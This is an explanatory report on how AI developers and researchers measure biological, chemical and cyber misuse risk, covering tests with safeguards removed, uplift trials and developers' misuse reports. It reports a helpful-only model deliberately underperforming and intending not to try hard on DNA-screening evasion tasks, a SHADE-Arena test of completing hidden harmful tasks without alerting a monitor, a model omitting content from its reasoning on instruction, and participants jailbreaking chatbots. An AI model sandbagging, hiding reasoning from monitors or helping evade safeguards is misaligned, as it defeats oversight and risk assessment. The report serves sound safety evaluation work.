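Developers can switch off the classifiers, and they usually get past refusal training by testing a helpful-only version of the model. They can also train the model further on the subject of the test to see how good it could become. And they can give it clearer instructions, more attempts, more time to reason, and tools such as web search.

"Without safeguards" can mean different things within one document. Anthropic tested Mythos 5's biological abilities partly on the final model, which keeps its refusal training, and partly on an earlier helpful-only version. It used the helpful-only version for expert red-teaming, for trials with human participants and for automated tests about known biological weapons, where refusals would have lowered the scores. For most of its automated tests about novel weapons, it used the final model, because the tasks in those tests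 look like ordinary research and the model does not refuse them. The company did not compare the two versions directly, but expected their dangerous abilities to be broadly similar.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reports a test of whether the model could run an online influence campaign on its own. According to Anthropic, the fully trained model refused, and the helpful-only version remained well below the ability needed. The refusal alone would not have ruled out that the model could run such a campaign expertly. The helpful-only result indicates that, at that time, the model's limits would have prevented an autonomous campaign even if the refusals had failed.

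OpenAI used further training in a worst-case study of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025. Anyone who downloads such a model can train it to drop its refusals and to get better at dangerous tasks, so OpenAI tried this itself before the release. It trained the model for biology with web browsing available, and for cybersecurity on hacking exercises. After this training, the model still did worse than o3, a closed model which OpenAI had rated below its high-risk threshold in both subjects. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models of the time.

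This test is stronger than one that only removes refusals, because it allows for an attacker who improves the model. It is still limited by the effort and skill OpenAI put in. The weights stay in circulation, so someone with better training methods could try again years later.

Prompting can affect a model's measured ability as much as training does. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has to complete a hidden harmful task without alerting a monitor, Mythos 5 almost never succeeded with the standard prompt, because it kept mentioning the hidden task in reasoning that the monitor could read. Anthropic used an automated search to find a better prompt, and the success rate rose to 9.2%. Further training helped less. A tester who used only the standard prompt would have reported an ability close to zero. The test concerns sabotage by the model rather than misuse by a person, but misuse tests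 can underestimate ability in the same way.

### Reporting results before and after safeguards

In March 2025, researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, published *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025). The paper argued that developers should test each model before and after adding safeguards and disclose both results, if necessary only to a government body.

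The argument for publishing both results rests on their four possible combinations. A model with no dangerous ability and strong refusals is probably safe to release in any form. A model with no dangerous ability but weak refusals may still be safe to release, but the developer should fix its safeguards before building something more capable. A model with a dangerous ability and strong refusals may be acceptable in a monitored service but not as a download, and the developer has to guard the weights against theft. A model with a dangerous ability and weak refusals should not be released in any form until its safeguards improve. If a developer publishes only one of the two results, outsiders can't tell which case applies.

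At the time, few companies published test results both with and without safeguards. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its models but did not say how often it still refused or report results with safeguards on. Meta described some cybersecurity tests as running "without guardrails", although the models kept refusing. OpenAI came closest, publishing results for both versions of its o1 model. Outside evaluators mostly had access only to deployed systems.

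Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards either. In their case study, they instead gave four models about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry related to weapons, which the models almost never refused, and used the scores as a lower limit on hidden ability. They then had a language model rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a safety classifier judged unsafe, and measured how often the four models complied.

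GPT-4o and o1 both scored between 70% and 75% on the multiple-choice questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with 10% to 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied about as rarely as o1 and scored lower, at 55% and 45%. If society regards a score above 60% as dangerous, o1's weights need to be well guarded, GPT-4o needs to refuse dangerous requests more reliably before any release, and the other two might be safe even if anyone could download them. If the threshold is 80%, all four might be acceptable.

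Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers illustrate the method and are not a final assessment of the models. The 60% threshold is arbitrary, and with 39 requests, the difference between 10% and 15% compliance is two answers. Recognising the right option in a list is also very different from helping someone make a weapon, so the suggestion that two of the models might be safe to publish needs much better evidence than this test provides.

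Critics of the proposal could say that one good result is enough, because a model's refusals do not matter yet if it has no dangerous abilities, and no one can use its hidden abilities if its refusals are reliable. Bowen and colleagues reply that having both results helps people plan for the next model and for when the safeguards fail. Keeping a helpful-only version on a company's servers also creates a security risk, which they consider manageable with strict access rules.

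### From the safety gap to FUSE

Later in 2025, the same group expressed the difference between the two results as a single number in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025). They tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. They defined a model's effective dangerous capability as its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, multiplied by the share of dangerous requests it complied with. The safety gap is how much this product rises when someone removes the safeguards.

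Suppose a large model answers 80% of the questions correctly and complies with 10% of the requests. Its effective dangerous capability is the product of the two, 0.08. If removing the safeguards raises compliance to 95% and leaves accuracy unchanged, the product rises to 0.76, a gap of 0.68. A small model with the same compliance rates but 50% accuracy would have a gap of about 0.43.

Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap between capability with safeguards on and off grew with the size of the Llama models. As the example shows, this should happen wherever larger models know more and the safeguards are removed completely, even if the larger models' refusals are no weaker.

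The measure is crude because a model with no relevant knowledge that answers every question would still score about 0.25 on four-option questions by guessing. The test sets were small, and the researchers tried only two ways of removing safeguards, so better methods might have revealed more capability. Llama 3 is a 2024 family, so the scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The work will remain useful as a method for testing open-weight models, since anyone can test them with safeguards off without asking the developer.

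A newer framework avoids the single number. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology and kept three results apart:

- knowledge, from 3,773 multiple-choice questions
- defence, from conversations in which an automated attacker pressed the model over five rounds
- harm, from how often the model complied with 200 open questions and how usable its answers were

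Models with similar knowledge could differ greatly in defence. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 scored almost the same on knowledge but about 30 points apart on defence, on a 100-point scale.

FUSE also tested models with filters that it could not switch off. Three Claude Opus models returned an empty reply, with no refusal or error message, in 68% to 79% of conversation turns. Jin and colleagues infer that a filter between the model and the user removed the replies. Their expected harm score multiplies the share of questions answered by the average severity of the answers. Because the score depends heavily on how empty replies are interpreted, they calculated it in two ways.

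| Model | Expected harm if silence counts as safe | Expected harm if the model would have answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.6 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.1 | 66.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.3 | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63.9 | 77.2 |

The first column describes what reaches a user, and there Opus 4.8 looks safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo, a far weaker model from 2023. It looks more dangerous than GPT-3.5 Turbo in the second column, which is a pessimistic guess about the model without the filter. That guess assumes Opus 4.8 would have answered every question that came back empty, and as severely as it answered the others.

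Opus 4.8's own refusals may well be better than that. It scored 98.5 out of 100 for defence in the 57 of 298 conversations where none of its replies were empty, but the filter may have let through the easier conversations.

The filters may also have lowered the knowledge scores, because FUSE marks an empty reply to a multiple-choice question as wrong. Claude's accuracy in biology fell from 84.7% with Opus 4.5 to 78.4% with Opus 4.8, while its accuracy in chemistry rose from 71.2% to 78.6%. Either a stricter filter or weaker knowledge of biology could explain this pattern.

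FUSE's absolute numbers deserve little weight because another language model graded the answers and scored them about 18 points more harmful on average than three human experts did. Jin and colleagues therefore use the grades only to rank models.

### What a helpful-only version can miss

Helpful-only training is meant to remove refusals without changing other behavior, but it does not always do either. Helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, to a lesser extent, Opus 4.5 still refuse some harmful requests. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 is also more likely than the ordinary model to do badly on an arithmetic test on purpose when it has a goal and reads that a high score would interfere with it. Some helpful-only models go along with users' delusions. If someone planning an attack made a mistake, such a model might encourage them where the ordinary model would have pointed out the mistake,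 which would make the helpful-only model a worse adviser than its test scores suggest.

Removing refusals may also expose another trained habit instead of the model's knowledge. When asked politically sensitive questions about China, the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B refuses in 21% of cases and gives an answer favourable to the Communist Party in another 72.5%. A version altered so that it no longer refuses gives favourable answers in 96.5% of cases, so a tester would still learn little about what the model had learned about the subject.

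Better training can reduce several of these faults, for example by teaching the model a coherent character that helps with everything, instead of only training it to comply. But one version of this approach made deliberate underperformance more common.

Anthropic checked its tests of Mythos 5 for signs of refusal or deliberate underperformance by having another model, Claude Mythos Preview, read 2,440 test transcripts, 1,700 of them from the helpful-only version. Researchers then reviewed the nine transcripts with suspicious scores. In six, the helpful-only model had considered refusing but decided to help. In two, which concerned getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, its reasoning showed that it intended not to try too hard. The ninth was harmless.

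The company concluded that the effect on its results was probably small. The model generally helped even when its responses expressed doubts, it tended to point out weaknesses in its own work, and several of the most important tests did not look harmful enough to make it hesitate. In a separate check of about 1,450 simulated investigations, the helpful-only version otherwise behaved much like the ordinary one.

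These reasons are sensible, and nine cases in 2,440 is a low rate, but the method works best when a model writes down its reluctance. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 could follow instructions about what to leave out of its written reasoning 64% of the time. A transcript with no sign of reluctance is therefore weaker evidence than one from a model without that skill, though the finding does not show that Mythos 5 hid anything in the biology tests.

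Even a model that never refuses may score below its actual capability if the tester does not know how to use it. In Anthropic's chemical tests, the model gave more capable help to people who had more expertise and worked harder to get it. Any result is therefore a lower limit on capability, and a low score is reassuring only if the testers tried about as hard as a serious attacker would.

A high score does not by itself show uplift, because the same answers may be in a textbook, or a novice may be unable to act on them. Measuring uplift requires trials with human participants.

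### Hidden and missing abilities

The tests so far are based on the assumption that the model has the ability in its weights and that safeguards block its use. If the developer removed the relevant texts before training, the model may not have the ability at all.

For *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions trained some small models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data that excluded texts related to biological threats. These models did poorly on questions about biological threats but as well as the other models on unrelated questions. They also resisted further training on the missing material, up to 300 million words and word fragments of it. Safeguards added after training failed with less than a tenth as much. However, the models trained on filtered data could still use the dangerous information if someone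 put it in the prompt.

Filtering training data would probably protect less well against hacking than against misuse of pathogens. Much of what someone needs to know about a particular pathogen is in a limited number of specialised texts, and a model that isn't trained on them cannot easily work it out. Hacking draws on general programming skill, which a developer cannot filter out without ruining the product. In an invented example, a developer removes material about cyberattacks from the training data, and the new model scores 80% on a hacking test. It would have scored 90% without the filtering, and its predecessor scored 30%, so the filtering removed only a sixth of the improvement.

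A larger model may also be better at reconstructing missing knowledge from what remains, so the result for 6.9 billion parameters may not hold for today's largest models.

A tester can tell a hidden ability from a missing one by first testing a version of the model that does not refuse. If this version scores much higher than the deployed system, the safeguards were hiding the ability. If the score stays low, the tester can train the model to answer such questions using examples that contain none of the facts in the test. If the score then improves, that also points to a hidden ability, because the training could not have taught the model those facts.

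If that fails as well, the tester trains the model on the material that was filtered out and records how much training it needs to match an unfiltered model. Catching up quickly suggests that the model already had most of the ability. Whether or not it did, the filtering would give little protection once the weights are public.

If a model scores poorly, testers can put the relevant documents in its prompt to see whether it lacks only the facts or also the skill to use them. They can also ask about related harmless subjects, such as ordinary virology, to see whether the developer removed a narrow ability or built a model that is bad at biology in general.

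In the invented hacking example, the 80% score from the first step would show that the model has most of the ability. The tester would still have to find out how much further training it takes to recover the other 10 points.

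## Trials that measure help to people

An uplift trial measures how much better people do a task with a model's help. Researchers recruit participants, usually novices, and randomly assign them to work with or without the model. Random assignment tends to spread skilled and persistent people evenly across the groups, especially when the groups are large. Both groups can normally search the internet. Graders then score the work, ideally without knowing who had the model, and the difference between the groups' scores is an estimate of how much the model helps beyond internet search.

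Suppose 10% of the internet group and 30% of the model group succeed. The model group's success rate is three times as high. Some trials report an odds ratio instead, which gives a higher figure. The odds of success here are 1 to 9 for the internet group and 3 to 7 for the model group, so the odds ratio is about 3.9.

A trial's result depends on whether the model can refuse to help. Suppose a helpful-only model would raise the success rate from 10% to 40%, but the deployed system refuses nine participants in ten, who then fall back on the internet. Only 13% of the model group would succeed. About 30 people per group would usually be enough to detect the difference between 10% and 40%, but detecting the difference between 10% and 13% would take nearly 1,800 per group. A trial of ordinary size would therefore probably find no statistically significant difference. That finding would be roughly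 right for the deployed system, but it would miss the 30-point increase the model could produce without refusals.

A trial's result also depends on whether participants can get round refusals. A participant paid by the hour may give up when the model declines, while an attacker can reword the request, look up a jailbreak or switch to another model.

### The trials of January 2024

The two best-known early trials tested models that are long out of date. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) reported a study by the research institute RAND in which 15 three-person teams planned biological attacks. All the teams could use the internet. According to Walsh (2024), one team in each of four scenarios also had an unnamed chatbot, and another team had a different one. The chatbots dated from summer 2023 and could refuse requests, but teams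 used jailbreaks, so refusals may have slowed the teams without stopping them.

The plans made with chatbots were not significantly more viable than the others. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a later survey of such trials, gives the p-value as 0.64, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur 64% of the time if the chatbots made no difference. With so few teams, though, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. The result was also sensitive to who was on each team, a weakness that the researchers acknowledged and that a forum post, *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, highlights. Walsh thought RAND had overstated its finding when it concluded that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, because the study tested only planning.

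The second trial, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), had 50 biology experts and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned people within each group to use the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4 (VentureBeat, *OpenAI study reveals surprising role of AI in future biological threat creation*). Participants then answered questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI found "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, which was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

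DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) reported that the experts used a research version of GPT-4 without the usual guardrails. The students used the standard model. Refusals therefore do not explain why the experts gained so little, but refusals may have reduced the students' gains. Comparing the two groups can't show whether they did, because the groups also differed in training.

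In a better design, comparable people use different versions of the same model. Gupta and colleagues list one such trial, which Anthropic ran in 2024 with 30 experts in three groups, using both the ordinary Claude 3 and a helpful-only version. If the helpful-only group alone had done well, refusals would probably have explained the difference. Anthropic found no significant uplift, but with about ten people per group, it would probably have missed a moderate effect.

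### Newer trials

Anthropic's 2025 trial gave participants up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 contractors used either basic internet resources alone or those resources plus Claude with its safeguards off. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Gupta and colleagues report that scores were 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These figures reflect the models' capabilities without refusals. They have no confidence intervals, and in groups this small, one or two strong participants could shift them noticeably.

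The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives a more precise estimate for a narrower task, writing step-by-step instructions for a virology experiment. The odds that people without a scientific background wrote a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with leading models as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect from a trial by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In the trial, 57 novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks for up to 13 hours each. Those given models could switch between several ordinary, safeguarded ones, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, once it came out, Claude Opus 4. Models raised accuracy about three and a half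 times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

The safeguards seem to have hindered few people. Among participants with access to models, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This figure comes from an analysis of what participants wrote, so anyone who did not mention safeguards counts as having had no difficulty. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use in realistic situations. The evidence doesn't support a conclusion that broad, because the tasks were test questions about laboratory work, and at least one of the test sets leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Safeguards that allow such questions may still block someone who openly asks for help with a weapon.

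On one set of tasks, a long virology design problem, the models made no clear difference. The internet group scored 58% and the model group 53%. Both groups received the scientific paper that describes the method, which left the models less to add. The researchers also accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions, and the models refused some requests. The scores alone can't show how much each of these three factors affected the result.

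Amazon ran the largest trial, in which 527 people planned attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Gupta and colleagues, most of them from the company, divided the participants for each type of weapon into three groups. One group planned without the model, a second planned with it, and a third planned without it on the first day and used it to revise the plan on a second day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of a grading scale, for new and revised plans alike.

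Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then trained the model not to give the kinds of help identified in the trial, updated its content filter and repeated the test. The uplift fell below the threshold. Bowen and colleagues called for this kind of before-and-after reporting, although the retest does not show whether the ability is still in the weights.

The first test found no material uplift for biological weapons. Blanket refusal can't be the reason, because a keyword count found that the model gave technical instructions in at least one conversation for 96% of the biological plans made with it. But the count can't show whether the model refused to help with the hardest steps, and the paper gives no refusal rate.

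Active Site, a non-profit, ran the largest trial in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks such as growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Of those with models, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

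The table lists the trials that compared people with and without a model.

| Date | Trial | Model | Safeguards | Participants | Task | Effect of the model (95% interval where reported) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | RAND, Mouton and colleagues | Two unnamed chatbots | On, with jailbreaks | 15 teams of three | Plan a biological attack | No significant difference |
| January 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | Off for experts, on for students | 50 experts, 50 students | Answer questions on creating a biological threat | At most mild, not significant |
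| 2024 | Anthropic, in Gupta and colleagues | Claude 3 | Ordinary and helpful-only versions | 30 experts | Mixed weapons-related tasks | No significant uplift |
| 2025 | Anthropic, in Gupta and colleagues | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Off | 8–10 per group | Plan to acquire a biological weapon | Scores 2.53 and 1.70 times as high |
| 2025 | UK AISI | Leading models | Not given | Non-experts | Write a virology protocol | Odds ratio 4.7 (2.8–7.9) |
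| February 2026 | Active Site, Hong and colleagues | Leading models of mid-2025 | Classifiers off | 153 novices | Complete three laboratory tasks | Success rate 0.79 times as high (0.24–2.62) |
| February 2026 | Scale AI and SecureBio, Zhang and colleagues | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | On | 57 novices | Computer-based biology tasks | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) |
| July 2026 | Amazon, Gupta and colleagues | Unreleased model | Tested before and after added safeguards | 527 non-experts | Plan attacks with four types of weapon | Material uplift for radiological plans only, none on retest |

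The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. The trials by Active Site and by Scale AI and SecureBio fit this pattern, but Amazon's participants showed no material uplift in biology even though they also worked at computers. The trials differ in their tasks, models, safeguards and grading, so the contrast between computer and laboratory work can't fully explain their different results.

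### Working through a null result

A trial may show no effect because the model did not help, the model refused, participants used it poorly, or the sample was too small. In the Active Site trial, the main problem is the small number of successes. Refusals are an unlikely explanation, and the models probably gave modest help.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was therefore 0.79 times the rate without, but two more successes in the model group would have raised that ratio to 1.18. Its confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with any effect from cutting the success rate to about a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6.

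Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the model group, far higher than they observed. Outside forecasts were also too high. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts, whose forecasts came out at 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%, and about a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, which would have raised it to about 17%.

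A null result had about a 95% chance if the models had no effect and a 27% chance if they tripled the odds. The likelihood ratio is therefore roughly 3.5 to 1 in favour of no effect over a tripling, but only about 1.5 to 1 over a doubling. The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence for no effect, because the model group did slightly worse than the internet group, but they are far from ruling out a doubling.

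The trial is more informative about how hard the work is. With only four successes among 77 people, the true success rate for similar novices with those models is probably below 13%. This estimate doesn't depend on how much the models helped, and it is reassuring about what such novices could do in eight weeks under those conditions.

The smaller steps give more data, and the model group did better on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. It also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. In that task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves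 less weight than the main result, but it suggests a modest benefit.

The models could still have refused with the classifiers off, but the tasks were ordinary laboratory procedures with nothing openly harmful about them. The transcripts point instead to errors by the models, which often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents in the DNA assembly task. People with models asked for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to ask for the right ones, which is direct evidence that the models failed to help with this step.

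Counting refusals in the transcripts is normally the best way to check whether safeguards caused a null result. Zhang and colleagues raise the idea of giving suspicious users plausible but wrong answers instead of refusing. If developers did this, the check would fail because the transcripts would look like those of a model that did not know the subject.

It is harder to tell whether participants used the models poorly. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image. A photograph of a failing experiment might have helped the model find the fault. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, so more of the same use would probably not have changed much, but more skilful use might have. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that are hard to describe in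 text.

In computer-based trials, researchers can check whether participants use a model poorly by also giving the same tasks to the model alone. On a molecular biology test, Zhang and colleagues found that the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with access to models scored 25%. The novices did much better than they would have without help, but only about half as well as the best model alone. According to Anthropic, getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers who know such models well.

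### Stand-in tasks, paid participants and ageing models

No trial can let people carry out an attack, so every task is a substitute. Amazon's experts had to judge from written plans whether an attack would work. Active Site supplied an equipped laboratory, so the job was easier than a real project, where people would have to buy materials and set up a lab themselves. It also barred participants from studying at home or asking anyone for advice, which made the job harder. These differences affect both groups, but they can still change the uplift, for example if a model is most useful for the parts that the trial left out.

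The participants also stand in for real attackers. In the Active Site trial, 81% were undergraduates, and they earned an hourly wage. Amazon gave its participants a page about an imaginary attacker's life and motives, a limited budget and six hours to produce a first plan. A real attacker might spend months on it. For three of the four weapon types, Amazon accepted only people who had taken at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. It reasoned that complete beginners could not act on the advice and that experts would not need it.

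The second half of that reasoning is open to dispute. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a critique of the Active Site trial, argues that help for experts matters more to the risk of an extreme catastrophe and will come first. An expert who already knows the standard methods may lack only one difficult piece of the plan, and a trial with novices would not show whether the model can provide it. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, published an account by one of the researchers who ran the trial. The account agrees that trials with expert teams are essential, but warns that such teams are harder to recruit and that success in new research is harder to define.

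Newer models also come out before a trial's results do. The Active Site trial ran from June to August 2025, and its results came out the following February. Developers released four new frontier models during the trial. It cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, which is too slow for a company that may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

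Companies can run smaller trials more often. Participants using Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, wrote virology protocols that averaged 4.3 critical failures, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card. The average was 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. No participant produced a complete protocol. Participants clearly did better with Mythos Preview, but they did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, so differences of about one failure may be due as much to chance as to the model.

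Three months later, Anthropic ran no uplift trial for Claude Opus 5. It judged that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5 and relied on automated tests, although Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on several of the biology tests. Skipping the trial saved effort on a model that probably added little new risk, but it means no trial has measured how much Opus 5 helps people.

The METR account proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the faster tests that developers use for each release. The proposal applies only to releases that a developer can partly reverse, for instance by tightening the safeguards on a model it hosts, and so does not apply to open-weight models.

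Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes tests of Beam, an open-weight model. Beam scored 61% on a test of practical knowledge about human pathogens, where a score of 31% is above the median expert's. Yet when 20 novices tried a task with either Beam or Kimi K3, another open-weight model, the median score was zero in both groups. With at least half the participants scoring zero, the task could hardly have shown a modest difference between the models. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 also doesn't show how much either helps a novice beyond what the internet already offers, since both could help equally or not at all.

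## Developers' reports of misuse on their platforms

Uplift trials use paid participants in place of attackers. AI companies can also watch real attackers, because anyone who misuses a hosted model does so on the company's servers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish reports on the misuse they find. These reports are some of the best public evidence about who tries to misuse AI and what they want from it. However, they leave out every attempt the company missed, and they describe what people achieved with the safeguards on.

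### How developers find misuse

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists four ways the company learns of suspicious activity: detection tools, its enforcement team, partners who share intelligence, and public sources. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user was. They ban the accounts, use what they learn to improve the classifiers, and sometimes warn governments or other companies.

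Safeguards can produce evidence of misuse as well as hide it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a classifier that blocked a request for help with a grant application about a virus. The block led investigators to a hidden service that dozens of scientists were using. Investigators get no such lead from a user whose requests never trigger a classifier.

Many malicious users make requests that look ordinary. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake dating profiles, and at least 25,000 people talked to them during two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to the model read like those of a normal role-play app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. OpenAI describes a similar "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or fixing some code, that can be innocent or part of an attack. The company looks for patterns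 in a user's behaviour instead of judging each exchange separately.

### What a platform cannot see

A developer cannot see what its users do with other companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different stages of an operation. A few months earlier, OpenAI had banned a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing and asked it how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not tell whether the group did so, or with which model. In another case, OpenAI linked an influence operation on Anthropic's platform to an actor it had banned the year before, but only because Anthropic had published its findings. In IT Brew's *OpenAI releases disruption report for malicious uses of AI*, Zohaib Ahmed, who runs a company that sells deepfake detection, says that attackers switch models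 when they get banned.

Misuse of downloaded models is harder still to track, since no company receives the traffic. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* that attackers would run their models locally within a year and that developers would lose sight of this misuse. That was too pessimistic, because spies and criminals were still using Claude heavily in the summer of 2026. But the reports cannot show how many others had already switched to local models.

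In one of Anthropic's cases, a consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service, covering about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic could see the platform being built, and it banned the consultant. But the finished platform runs on local models, so the ban did not affect it, and Anthropic cannot see how the intelligence service uses it.

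Even on its own models, a developer may be unable to read the traffic or tell who sent it. Some business customers have agreements under which the company keeps no record of their requests, and the service for virus researchers used one to hide its content. Stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a model and bill the owner's account, can make it hard to tell an intruder's requests from the owner's. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, so the requests were mixed with those of the keys' real owners. Many people can also share one resold account. Anthropic found one that served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days.

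Developers also often can't see what happens after a conversation. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI said it could not independently verify what a Russian-speaking malware developer did outside its platform. Developers can see more when the model carries out the attack itself. Several of Anthropic's 2026 cases involved AI agents, models that use software tools to work through a task with little supervision. Because the agents ran commands inside victims' networks, Anthropic could see the break-ins as well as the preparation.

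### No malicious hacking found on Fable or Mythos

The September 2026 report covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including hacking, fraud, biology and conventional weapons. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, so their number does not indicate how common misuse is.

The hacking cases are serious. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to rebuild its malware whenever a security product detected it, and targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. A group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, targeted about 50 organisations. Criminals stole more than a terabyte of data from one technology company. All of them used Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, and says their safeguards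 greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks.

Low capability cannot explain this finding, given Mythos 5's test results.

Part of the explanation may be that Fable 5 was open to the public for only about 65 of the roughly 270 days the report covers, because of its June launch and suspension. If Anthropic would normally find 20 notable hacking operations in such a period, and a tenth of new operations ran on Fable whenever it was available, the expected number of Fable operations would be 20 × 0.24 × 0.1, or about 0.5. The chance of finding none would then be about 62%, even if Fable's safeguards had no effect. Mythos went only to vetted organisations, which are likely to include few attackers.

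Blocking is also a plausible explanation. But if Anthropic files a session under the model that answered, an attack that began on Fable and fell back to Opus 4.8 would appear in the report as misuse of Opus. It is also unclear whether a blocked attempt counts as activity in the phrase "no malicious activity".

Attackers may not have needed the newer models. The Chinese-speaking group used Claude to search for flaws in network equipment, and one of its automated workflows found more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about) in a month. An attacker who can get these results from an older model with looser safeguards has little reason to struggle with a newer one. Some attackers still wanted the best model available. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, partly in a failed attempt to reach a Claude model that Anthropic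 had not yet released.

Anthropic may also have missed some misuse, although this is less likely on Fable 5 than on its other models because Anthropic stores all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days. Stolen keys and resold accounts would still have hidden who was using the model.

The published finding is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but Anthropic probably has data that would be. It could check whether the accounts it banned for hacking with Opus had also tried Fable. If many had tried and been blocked by the filter, blocking would explain much of why so little misuse of Fable was recorded. If hardly any had tried, deterrence, lack of interest or satisfaction with the older models would be more likely explanations than blocking.

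### Five biology cases

The same report describes five cases of dual-use biological research, meaning work that could lead to a medicine or vaccine but also to a weapon. Anthropic withholds the names of the institutions and countries and does not claim that the scientists meant harm. The cases are evidence about what the safeguards did, but only weak evidence about how many people want to build a biological weapon.

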